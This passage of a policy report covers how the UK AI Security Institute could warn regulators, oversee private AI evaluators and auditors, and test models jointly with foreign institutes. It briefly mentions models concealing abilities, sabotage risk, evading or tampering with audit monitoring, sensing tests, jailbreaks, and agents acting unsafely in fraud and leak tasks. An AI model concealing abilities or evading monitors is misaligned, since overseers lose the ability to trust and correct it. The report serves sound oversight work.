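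AISI's findings clearly reached the Bank. The July report cites AISI's public website and mentions no private briefing, although there may have been one. It is harder to tell how much the findings changed, because the Bank also cited figures from Anthropic, Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks, and would probably have called the April meeting without AISI's results. AISI's main contribution was to compare models from different companies independently and to explain the limits of its tests, which a company selling a security product has less reason to do.

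In April CMORG called the industry "prepared", and in July the Financial Policy Committee described a significant increase in risk. The two statements are largely compatible, because CMORG was assessing the industry's readiness rather than the danger, and stronger models had appeared by July. But CMORG includes the banks and made its statement before the authorities had published their advice, so the statement is weak evidence that the banks could cope.

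Finance is also an unusually easy case, because the Bank has its own analysts, a forum that can meet within days and long experience of testing firms' defences. A small regulator without these might read the same post from AISI and have nobody to turn it into instructions.

### What each channel needs

If AISI found that an unreleased model could exploit an unknown flaw in software that half the banks use, it would need to brief a few people in confidence rather than publish the finding. Those people would need security clearances, and AISI's agreement with the developer would have to allow the briefing. The Bank and the FCA already run an AI Consortium whose terms could serve as a starting point. Members must keep confidential information secret, use it only for the consortium's purposes and declare conflicts of interest to the chairs. The terms for AISI's briefings would also have to let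 a regulator act on what it learned, including by warning a bank that is in danger.

Most people who have to act on a finding don't need all of it. Security teams often label documents under the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four main levels for how widely a document can be shared. CMORG marked its June guidance on frontier AI with the most open level. For the banking flaw, AISI and the NCSC could write four versions of the finding.

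| Label | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Named people at the Bank, the NCSC and the supplier | The flaw and the working attack |
| Amber | Banks that use the software | Which product has the flaw and how to protect it until a repair exists |
| Green | All financial firms | The kind of attack and the signs to look for |
| Clear | Everyone | What the model can do, how AISI measured it and the limits of the test |

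Writing four versions takes time, and the red one would normally go out first. The amber version needs the most care, because a criminal who learns which product is flawed can start looking for the flaw.

AISI and a regulator may read the same sentence differently, and staff exchanges help with this. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests lending experts to countries that lack them, and the same could work between AISI and a regulator. After six months at AISI, a bank supervisor would know how far to trust a success rate from a simulation. An AISI researcher at the energy regulator would learn which equipment can't be switched off. A small regulator may have only one AI specialist to lend, so someone needs to pay for a replacement. The regulator may also lose that specialist permanently if AISI pays better.

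A regulator should be able to ask AISI for a test, but it needs a precise question. AISI could help a health regulator find out how often a model leaves an allergy out of a discharge letter, but it can't usefully answer "Is this model safe for hospitals?" The regulator would supply realistic letters and decide which omissions were dangerous, and AISI would make sure the testers had set the model up properly. AISI also needs a way to refuse requests, or small questions will take staff time away from severe risks. It could reserve a tenth of its staff for requests and rank them by possible harm. With a staff of about 100, that would be roughly one person for each of ten regulators.

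Regulators also learn things AISI can't find out in a laboratory. For example, three hospitals using different apps might each report that their app invented a test result. If all three apps run on the same model, the fault may lie in the model, and AISI could investigate. Hospitals need a short standard form to record the model's version, the request and what happened. AISI needs someone responsible for answering these reports, because people stop sending them when nobody replies.

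The UK government's Vulnerability Monitoring Service is a useful model for follow-up. It sends each organisation specific instructions for repairing a weakness and tracks the problem until it is solved. The *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* requires government bodies to let the service scan their systems and to give it the information it needs. AISI could similarly record which regulator received each warning and what the regulator did next, although AISI has no comparable authority to demand an answer.

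France's institute, INESIA, is connected to regulators through its members. They include the national testing laboratory, LNE, and PEReN, a state team of data scientists that works for several regulators, including the competition, media and data protection authorities. If the media regulator has a question about an AI system, it can therefore ask people it already works with, who can bring in the cybersecurity agency or the computing researchers at Inria. This makes it easier for a regulator to request a test than in Britain, where it would have to approach AISI separately. But no banking or medicines regulator is a member of INESIA, so France would still need something like CMORG to get an urgent warning to its banks. Britain could link AISI to regulators in a similar way by attaching a few AISI staff to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where the competition, communications, data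 protection and financial conduct regulators already work together.

### A legal duty to answer

Even if all these channels work, a warning can go unanswered. Apollo Research wanted ministers to have a legal duty to respond to the hub's technical advice, similar to the duty in the Climate Change Act 2008. That Act created the Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts that recommends how much greenhouse gas Britain may emit in each five-year period. Ministers must consider its advice before setting the limit, and must publish their reasons if they set a different limit from the one it recommended. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must reply to Parliament by 15 October.

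Ministers can still reject the committee's advice, but the duty to reply makes it harder to ignore, because MPs and journalists know when the reply is due and can compare it with the recommendation. A similar duty would suit AISI because it would leave decisions to elected politicians without making AISI a regulator. But climate policy has some advantages that frontier AI lacks.

The Climate Change Committee measures progress against limits set in law. Britain has no such limits for AI, so ministers could satisfy the duty by acknowledging AISI's advice and promising to monitor the situation. The duty should therefore require a decision, a date and the name of the department or regulator responsible.

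The climate timetable, which gives the government 107 days to respond, from 30 June to 15 October, would also be too slow. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow by about two-thirds in that time. A law could give the government three months to respond to general advice and ten working days to respond to an urgent warning. If the advice was secret, ministers could reply to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material.

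A duty on ministers alone would also leave out many of the bodies that need to act, because ministers can't answer for an independent regulator. The financial system already has a partial solution. The Financial Policy Committee can require the FCA, and the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, to follow its recommendations or explain why they haven't. Parliament could give AISI the same power over other regulators, limited to a few formal recommendations a year so that small regulators don't have to spend too much time replying.

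A deadline could have helped with the rules for banks' technology suppliers. The authorities can oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the Commons Treasury Committee, complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal. A Treasury minister expected the first decisions on designation during the year, and in July the Bank was still stressing the importance of bringing the regime into operation. If AISI had formally recommended this in April under a three-month duty to respond, the Treasury would have had to give a date or explain the delay by July.

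## Overseeing private evaluators and auditors

A banking supervisor who reads AISI's findings about a model may also receive a report from a private firm that the developer hired to test it. Few supervisors could tell whether the firm had tested the model well. AISI has roughly 100 staff and can't test every model, so private firms will do much of the testing. Regulators and customers therefore need to know which reports to trust.

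### The assurance market

Four kinds of organisation sell or donate this work. Model testers, such as Apollo Research and METR, measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Auditors of company practice read internal records and interview staff to check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. Tool makers supply software for running tests or for monitoring a model in use. Certifiers, such as the standards company BSI, check an organisation against a published standard and issue a certificate. Some do more than one of these jobs. METR, for example, has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

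The official market figures cover much more than frontier models. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) valued the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, in gross value added (roughly, firms' sales minus the goods and services they buy in). It counted 524 companies and about 12,500 workers, and projected that the market would exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the roadmap as projecting nearly £20 billion by 2030, but the roadmap's date is 2035. The market would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion by 2035, and by about 63% a year to reach it by 2030.

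Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the 12,500 jobs to the organisations that grew up around AISI, such as Apollo and Faculty AI, but the government's figure covers the whole sector, including bias audits of ordinary business systems. The roadmap separately mentions 161 assurance firms and describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. Many of the 524 companies are probably developers or consultancies that do some assurance alongside their main business.

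The roadmap doesn't count how many firms work on frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and that a "select few" received early or privileged access. Far fewer than 161 firms, therefore, probably test unreleased frontier models regularly.

Some evaluators are paid by the developers they assess, while others rely on grants or government contracts. An evaluator that works for free still depends on the developer, because it could lose access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report.

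### What a hub could check

A hub that oversees evaluators would first want to check their competence. It could train a model to conceal a particular ability, give that model to several firms, and see which ones find the ability. This would reveal more than a list of staff qualifications, since a team of excellent engineers may still be poor at elicitation.

The hub would also check whether evaluators are independent of their clients. Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on the result, lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That rule is hard to apply here, because an evaluator whose only clients were six frontier companies paying equal fees would get about 17% of its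 income from each. It would need seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that evaluators could find clients outside frontier AI.

To judge an evaluator's methods, the hub needs to see the plan the evaluator wrote before the test, like the plans AISI writes for its own tests. The plan should be detailed enough for another team with the same access to repeat the test.

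Security matters because an evaluator may hold secrets from several competing developers. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see the test questions. So far they have used it only on small systems that no customer relies on.

Finally, the hub should check that evaluators disclose the limits of their work. A developer might announce that independent experts found no serious danger, even though the experts had three weeks, tested only the public version and never received the training records they requested. Each report should state which version the evaluator tested, for how long, and what the developer refused to share. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

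### Tools, grants and published methods

The least intrusive way to raise standards is to give evaluators good tools. A test in Inspect, AISI's free framework, combines a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them, and a scorer. A new firm can build on this software and concentrate on designing the tasks, though even a firm that uses Inspect competently may test for the wrong things. If evaluators share their Inspect files with the hub, its staff can rerun a test without rebuilding it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard if the government keeps supporting it, which would give AISI lasting influence on the field.

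Grants give the hub more influence because it can attach conditions, such as publishing the method or agreeing to a later recheck. AISI already funds research through a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, according to DIGIT. The roadmap added an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable systems, with a first round planned for spring 2026. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, listed it as active at the end of July but named no recipients. The fund equals about 1% of the market's value in 2024, so it can pay for prototypes but won't sustain many firms. Grants also give the hub no influence over bad evaluators that don't apply for them.

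A hub can reach every evaluator by publishing methods, and customers can then ask why a firm departed from them. However, developers may train their models to pass the published tests, and evaluators may follow the instructions and look for nothing else. A hub can reduce these risks by publishing what counts as good evidence and a few examples, while keeping the actual test questions secret.

### Accreditation and the British roadmap

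The roadmap set out three ways to improve quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. The UK government chose to start with individuals. It thought the market was too young for the other two, since few technical standards existed and firms offered very different services. It was also wary of certifying a process while experts still disagreed about which was best. Certification can also be slow. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, takes six months to a year on average. In that time, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would more than double at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026.

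Those reasons justify caution about detailed rules, but not leaving buyers with no information. The roadmap itself cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, began the work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes three tasks for the consortium's first year: write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurance staff need, and map the information they need from clients. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, lead the work on innovation and measurement. A month after the launch, the government broke up the department behind the roadmap. Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* recommends a similar order, starting with a code of conduct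 and shared norms, then a network of selected evaluators, and eventually certification.

The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) has a narrower job, which is to check organisations that check others. Suppose a software company wants to show that it manages AI risks properly:

1. The company sets up procedures that meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It covers leadership, risk management, performance reviews and continual improvement.
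2. A certifier such as BSI audits the company and issues a certificate.
3. UKAS assesses the certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency, partly by watching its auditors at work.

BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for this standard. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the pilot has ended and that other certifiers can apply. The certification company PECB (2026) says that UKAS accredited it in August 2026 to certify individuals who audit AI management systems.

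An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI risks, not whether its model can break into a hospital network. A certifier that is good at reviewing procedures may have no staff who can test for that. To accredit frontier testing, UKAS would need a standard written for such testing and assessors who had done it themselves.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a sensible division of labour for overseeing firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. AISI would help define what these firms must be able to do. UKAS would decide which firms qualify, reassess them, publish the list, and suspend or withdraw accreditation from any that fell short. AISI could lend UKAS specialists and supply models for competence tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate, which currently centres on security research.

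### Registers, repeat tests and removal

A public register would let a hospital or insurer look up an evaluator before relying on its report. A useful entry would show which subjects the evaluator is qualified in, who its main clients are, and whether it has been suspended. The register should list each subject separately, because a firm might be excellent at testing a model's hacking ability and know nothing about biology.

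A qualified firm can still do careless work, which the overseer can find by repeating some of its tests. Suppose that 10% of an evaluator's reports contain a serious fault. If the overseer picks reports at random and always recognises a fault, the chance of finding at least one in n reports is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

- Rechecking 10 reports gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.
- Rechecking 20 reports gives 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

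The overseer would have to recheck 29 reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty report. Rechecks can also miss faults, and if they catch only seven in ten, the chance falls to about 52% with 10 reports and 77% with 20.

It is just as important not to overreact to one fault. If a careful evaluator has faults in only 2% of its reports, a check of 10 reports has an 18% chance of finding at least one, and a check of 20 has a 33% chance. If all 10 rechecked reports are clean, the evaluator's true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. A single fault should therefore lead to a larger sample, unless the evaluator lied or concealed something.

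Repeating audits in full would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that even the most limited kind of frontier audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Repeating 20 of them would cost $6 million to $12 million, compared with AISI's annual budget of about $80 million. The overseer could instead repeat only the two or three results that each report's conclusion depends on. Developers would then have to keep the tested version of the model available, because a later version might behave differently.

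A frontier evaluator may write only five reports a year, too few for random sampling to reveal much. The overseer would rely more on competence tests and on what happens after release. Apollo Research's *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem* recommends collecting data on real incidents and using them to "evaluate the evaluators". If a model caused serious harm, reviewers would look at how evaluators had tested it. Reviewers should not blame a firm hired to test knowledge of biology for missing a hacking ability. Serious incidents are also rare, so an evaluator could do poor work for years before one exposed it.

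The strongest sanction is to remove an evaluator from the register, but this matters only if registration brings benefits. The government could hire only registered firms for sensitive work, or give them some legal protection. Brundage and colleagues note that a small auditor might decline a risky job because a developer could sue it over an unwelcome report. They propose a carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Tying this protection to registration would give evaluators a strong reason to maintain standards. An evaluator facing removal should be able to respond to the evidence and appeal, because developers could otherwise use complaints to get rid of a critic.

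### Levels of assurance for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* starts from the problem that an audit can be right about one model but misleading about the company. For example, auditors may approve the public model while staff use a more capable one internally with weaker controls, or the company may give the approved model a new tool a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its other models, computing hardware and decision-making. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor has checked.

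| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with some internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training and testing logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
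| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, with continuous monitoring and authority to investigate anything | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware and tamper-evident records as well, with surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

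The levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer could easily mislead people by advertising an "AAL-2 model" as if the level were a safety rating. The audit report should always give the conclusion alongside the level.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 with enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but these two dates are little more than guesses because both levels depend on ways of tracking computing use that nobody has yet made work at that scale.

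The paper calls for private organisations to carry out most audits under public oversight. It argues that governments struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors would keep control over AI from concentrating in one institution. AISI is partial evidence against the first claim, because it has recruited very good technical staff while paying less than companies do. But a team of its size couldn't also carry out multiyear audits of every frontier developer. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations, including Apollo and METR, that could benefit from demand for audits, though the paper acknowledges the dangers of auditors depending on their clients.

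One proposal for checking the auditors is a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after Enron and other accounting scandals to set standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. The AI version would accredit auditors, repeat some of their audits and withdraw accreditation where necessary. A government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could pay its staff more than government salaries. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it.

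### New demand from laws and pledges

Some customers already want audits. techUK, the industry association, says investors ask for evidence of assurance before they invest and insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. The state laws SB 813 and AB 1405 in California and SB 315 in Illinois added to the demand in 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California bills on 9 September. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop a scheme for approving "independent verification organizations". An approved organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

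SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a private auditor, but it indirectly encourages them to. A court hearing a case about harm from an AI system can treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer may therefore buy an audit as a precaution. It would also have a reason to prefer an auditor unlikely to find problems, since a damaging report might help a plaintiff.

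Under SB 813, the agency oversees private auditors. It must set up procedures to consider suspending an organisation for conflicts of interest, false statements in its reports or poor cybersecurity, among other failings. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 requires annual reports on an organisation's methods, governance and funding, but these need not include its audit findings. The law also doesn't require the agency to repeat any audits. Unless the agency adds repeat audits to its procedures, it could miss careless work that nobody complains about.

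AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that put the same agency in charge of enrolling auditors. Registration makes auditors easier to find and hold to account. Like SB 813, it will protect customers only if the state checks the quality of the auditors' work as well as their paperwork.

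The White House accord of 29 September could create more business for auditors than either California law, because it covers six of the largest companies in AI: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement, as the Associated Press reported. But the voluntary accord has no legal force, so the overseer can't make a company replace a poor auditor. The overseer could name the company publicly, if the White House wanted that.

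Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see problems during training and internal use, months before AISI receives a model. But they might also come to share the company's views, and daily contact with its safety team would make it harder to report that the team had ignored a warning.

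The pledges alone give no public body a say in who these evaluators are or a way to ensure they do good work. A hub could fill some of this gap through an agreement with the companies. Companies would choose evaluators from a list approved by an outside body, the evaluators would move on after a year or so, and their contracts would let them report a serious danger to the hub without asking the company first. The companies would probably resist the last condition most, but without it an embedded evaluator who knew about a danger might be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

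Britain has no equivalent law. The regulator that the Commons business committee proposed could require independent verification. Until such a regulator exists, the government could ask for audits when it buys AI for hospitals or defence. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of procurement rule, but it would not apply to developers that sell nothing to the state.

### Whether one hub should do all of this

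AISI already tests models and funds research. If it also judged private evaluators, it would sometimes be judging its own competitors. Suppose AISI reported that a model couldn't take over a hospital network, and a private evaluator then showed that it could. If AISI controlled the register, it would have a reason to find fault with the evaluator's method. It would also have a reason to be lenient with a firm it had funded, because removing that firm from the register would suggest that AISI had wasted public money.

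Some of the companies whose auditors AISI might oversee also help fund its research programme. AISI's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 research projects in its first round, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the project, equal to a fifth of that round, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. This money supports outside researchers and isn't evidence of bias in AISI's tests. But outsiders could reasonably object to AISI deciding whether OpenAI's auditor had been too lenient.

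The argument for combining the roles is that experts are scarce, which would make a separate regulator hard to staff. An overseer with no staff who had run evaluations would end up checking only whether evaluators had completed the required paperwork. The board that Brundage and colleagues propose could recruit its own experts, but it would probably need new legislation.

Using UKAS would be faster, since it already exists and has experience granting, suspending and withdrawing accreditation. UKAS doesn't test frontier models or fund evaluators, so it would have less reason to protect either. AISI would write the technical requirements and supply evidence about a firm's work, and UKAS would decide whether to grant or withdraw accreditation. UKAS should take some of its assessors from universities or foreign institutes, because if they all came from AISI, UKAS would in practice be approving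 AISI's decisions.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also keep AISI from funding research, mainly to avoid overstretching its technical staff. Moving grants for evaluators to another public body would remove a conflict of interest as well. AISI could still advise on which proposals were technically sound. When a private evaluator's result contradicts AISI's, a third team should repeat the test.

None of this addresses evaluators' dependence on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues called for progress on alternatives to that arrangement by the end of 2026. One option would be for developers to pay into a common fund, which the overseer would use to pay the auditor it assigns to each company. A developer could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it could still hinder a strict one by answering questions slowly.

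AISI also needs outside review. Its plan to have METR review the July incident is a good start, but AISI's evidence could help to accredit or remove METR as an evaluator, so each would have a reason to be lenient with the other. A foreign government's institute would be a better reviewer if it has the expertise and doesn't depend on AISI for its own tests.

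## Testing models jointly with other governments

A foreign institute can check AISI's work only if the two would get similar results when testing the same model. The International Network, a group of government AI institutes formed in November 2024, has used its joint tests mainly to learn when institutes' results agree and why they often differ.

### The International Network

Governments announced the group at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement, but Kenya became the tenth member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The statement listed things the members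 might do, such as coordinating research, sharing information and developing tests together, but set no specific goals.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members wanted to concentrate on the science of measuring AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The Network's work changed little, because its joint tests had been about methods from the start.

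Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time. The role seems to carry no authority over the other members, and AISI's main task in 2026 was to turn their discussions into written guidance. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the members agreed evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, describe the test well enough for others to repeat it, check their results for errors and report their uncertainty. The members had not settled how much evaluators should disclose or how flexible a standard report template should be. Both questions matter to an institute that wants to rely on another's report.

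The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting and remained a member of the Network. CAISI (2026) wrote in February that it would keep using the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and to promote good measurement.

### The July 2026 guidance

In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The members finished the document in time for that meeting, in Seoul. It is voluntary advice for third-party evaluators, so it requires nothing in law. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends roughly these steps:

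1. Decide what the test is for, and define the ability it should measure.
2. Choose an existing benchmark of suitable difficulty, and consider whether the model saw the answers in training.
3. Divide the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score.
4. If an AI model marks the answers, compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample.
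5. Keep full logs, and record the model version, the company hosting it, the code and the settings.
6. Report the uncertainty, and any sign that the model suspected a test.

AISI already tunes its setup on one set of tasks and measures on another, as the third step recommends. But this can leave few questions for the score. If a quarter of a 200-question benchmark is kept for scoring, a model that answers half of those 50 questions correctly has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If two institutes each drew their own 50 questions, their scores could differ by up to about 20 points by chance. Institutes that want to compare results should therefore agree on the same final set. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning.

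The guidance covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. It would help two institutes agree on a model's score in a science quiz, but it would help much less in agreeing whether the model could take over a company network. The AI Security Institute reports that the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

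### Three rounds of joint tests

The Network's first exercise was a pilot in October and November 2024, before the San Francisco meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on easy public benchmarks. The members wanted to see whether three teams would get the same results, and already knew that the model would do well.

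The second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and that Singapore ran the tests. Each institute then had people mark the answers in the languages they knew. The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of both.

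| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tasks and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths and reading in English; a third benchmark in 14 languages, run by the US |
| Multilingual safeguards | All members except the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Five kinds of harmful request, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu |
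| Agents: fraud and leaks | All members except the US | One closed and one open model, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages: the ten above without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi |
| Agents: hacking | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them | Two open models, unnamed | 119 capture-the-flag tasks from two benchmarks |

In the multilingual exercise, safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against breaches of intellectual property. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, the models sometimes warned the user about a request and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway, which a tester who looked only for a warning would have missed.

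The agents did much worse. On average across the nine languages, the closed model behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and leak tasks and the open one in about 23%. Safe behaviour meant, for example, refusing to make a fake identity, or leaving a password out of a message the agent had to post. The figures are low partly because a technical failure on a harmless task could also count against the agent. Singapore and South Korea followed up with their own test of whether agents leak data during routine work, when nobody is trying to trick them (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026).

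### British and American tests before release

The Network's exercises improved methods but gave nobody an early warning about an unreleased model. The British and American institutes had tried to provide such warnings together. They signed an agreement to collaborate in April 2024, and that autumn both tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October.

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of an Anthropic model's safety and its abilities in biology, hacking and software. They gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release. For biology they published only the American results, so outsiders couldn't compare the two institutes' findings on a subject where a mistake could be especially harmful.

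In 2026 the visible cooperation between the two institutes was on methods. They wrote a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the July guidance cites. Cooperation on unreleased models became less equal in September, when the White House asked companies to let American agencies test first. The American institute is also not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the hacking tests used software it had written. Neither report explains its absence.

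### Why two institutes get different scores

In the pilot, the three institutes gave the model eight worked examples for the maths benchmark, GSM8K, and asked it to reason step by step. For the reading benchmark, SQuAD2.0, they let their methods differ. Some SQuAD2.0 questions have no answer in the text, so the benchmark also tests whether the model invents one. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

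| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Reading method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one, even though both teams used the same eight examples. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the teams found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different programs to pick out the final number. Too short a limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer, and the program then marks it wrong.

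The teams corrected this error. The reading scores are harder to deal with because none of them is wrong. The American team spent longer improving its prompt, so its 82.7 is closer to the best the model can do, while the British team's 73.3 is closer to what a user with a simple request would get. NAAIMES accepts such differences if the aim is to find a model's best performance, but wants the marking to be the same in every case.

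The margins of error also don't measure how much the method affects the scores. If they are standard errors, the standard error of the gap between the British and American reading scores is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The gap of 9.4 points is almost 19 times that, so chance can't explain it. For maths, the gap of 1.6 points is about twice its standard error of 0.8, so the two methods may not have fully agreed even after the correction.

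The third exercise covered other causes. In the hacking tests, the institutes changed one setting at a time for two models, E and F. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With its standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the Intercode benchmark and about 11% on the harder Cybench. Telling it to reason in more detail lowered its Intercode score to 62%, though a fuller statistical analysis found no clear effect from prompts overall.

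Removing the tool for running Python code barely changed the success rate, because the models ran it another way. But on Intercode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens without the tool, and Model F used 120 times as many. An institute that left out the tool and also set a low token limit would probably have reported a much weaker model.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped Model E, which mostly repeated itself. Seah and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to find the point where extra tokens stop helping and set the limit beyond it. That point moves as models improve. AISI found in 2026 that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, so an institute that kept the 2025 limit would badly underestimate that model's abilities.

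The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. Each model tried every task ten times, and on about half of the Intercode tasks (39 of 79 for Model E and 45 for Model F) it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If a model solves a task three times in ten, it scores 0.3 at an institute that averages the attempts and 1 at an institute that counts any success. Averaging suits a company that wants a reliable assistant, but it may understate the risk from a criminal who can keep trying until the model succeeds once.

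Some differences in results come from faulty tests. The instructions for one Intercode task gave the agent the filename "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. An institute that had repaired its copy of the benchmark would report higher scores for both models. The joint report also has an inconsistency, because its analysis shows that Model E got worse when the testers made its answers more random, but its summary attributes this to Model F.

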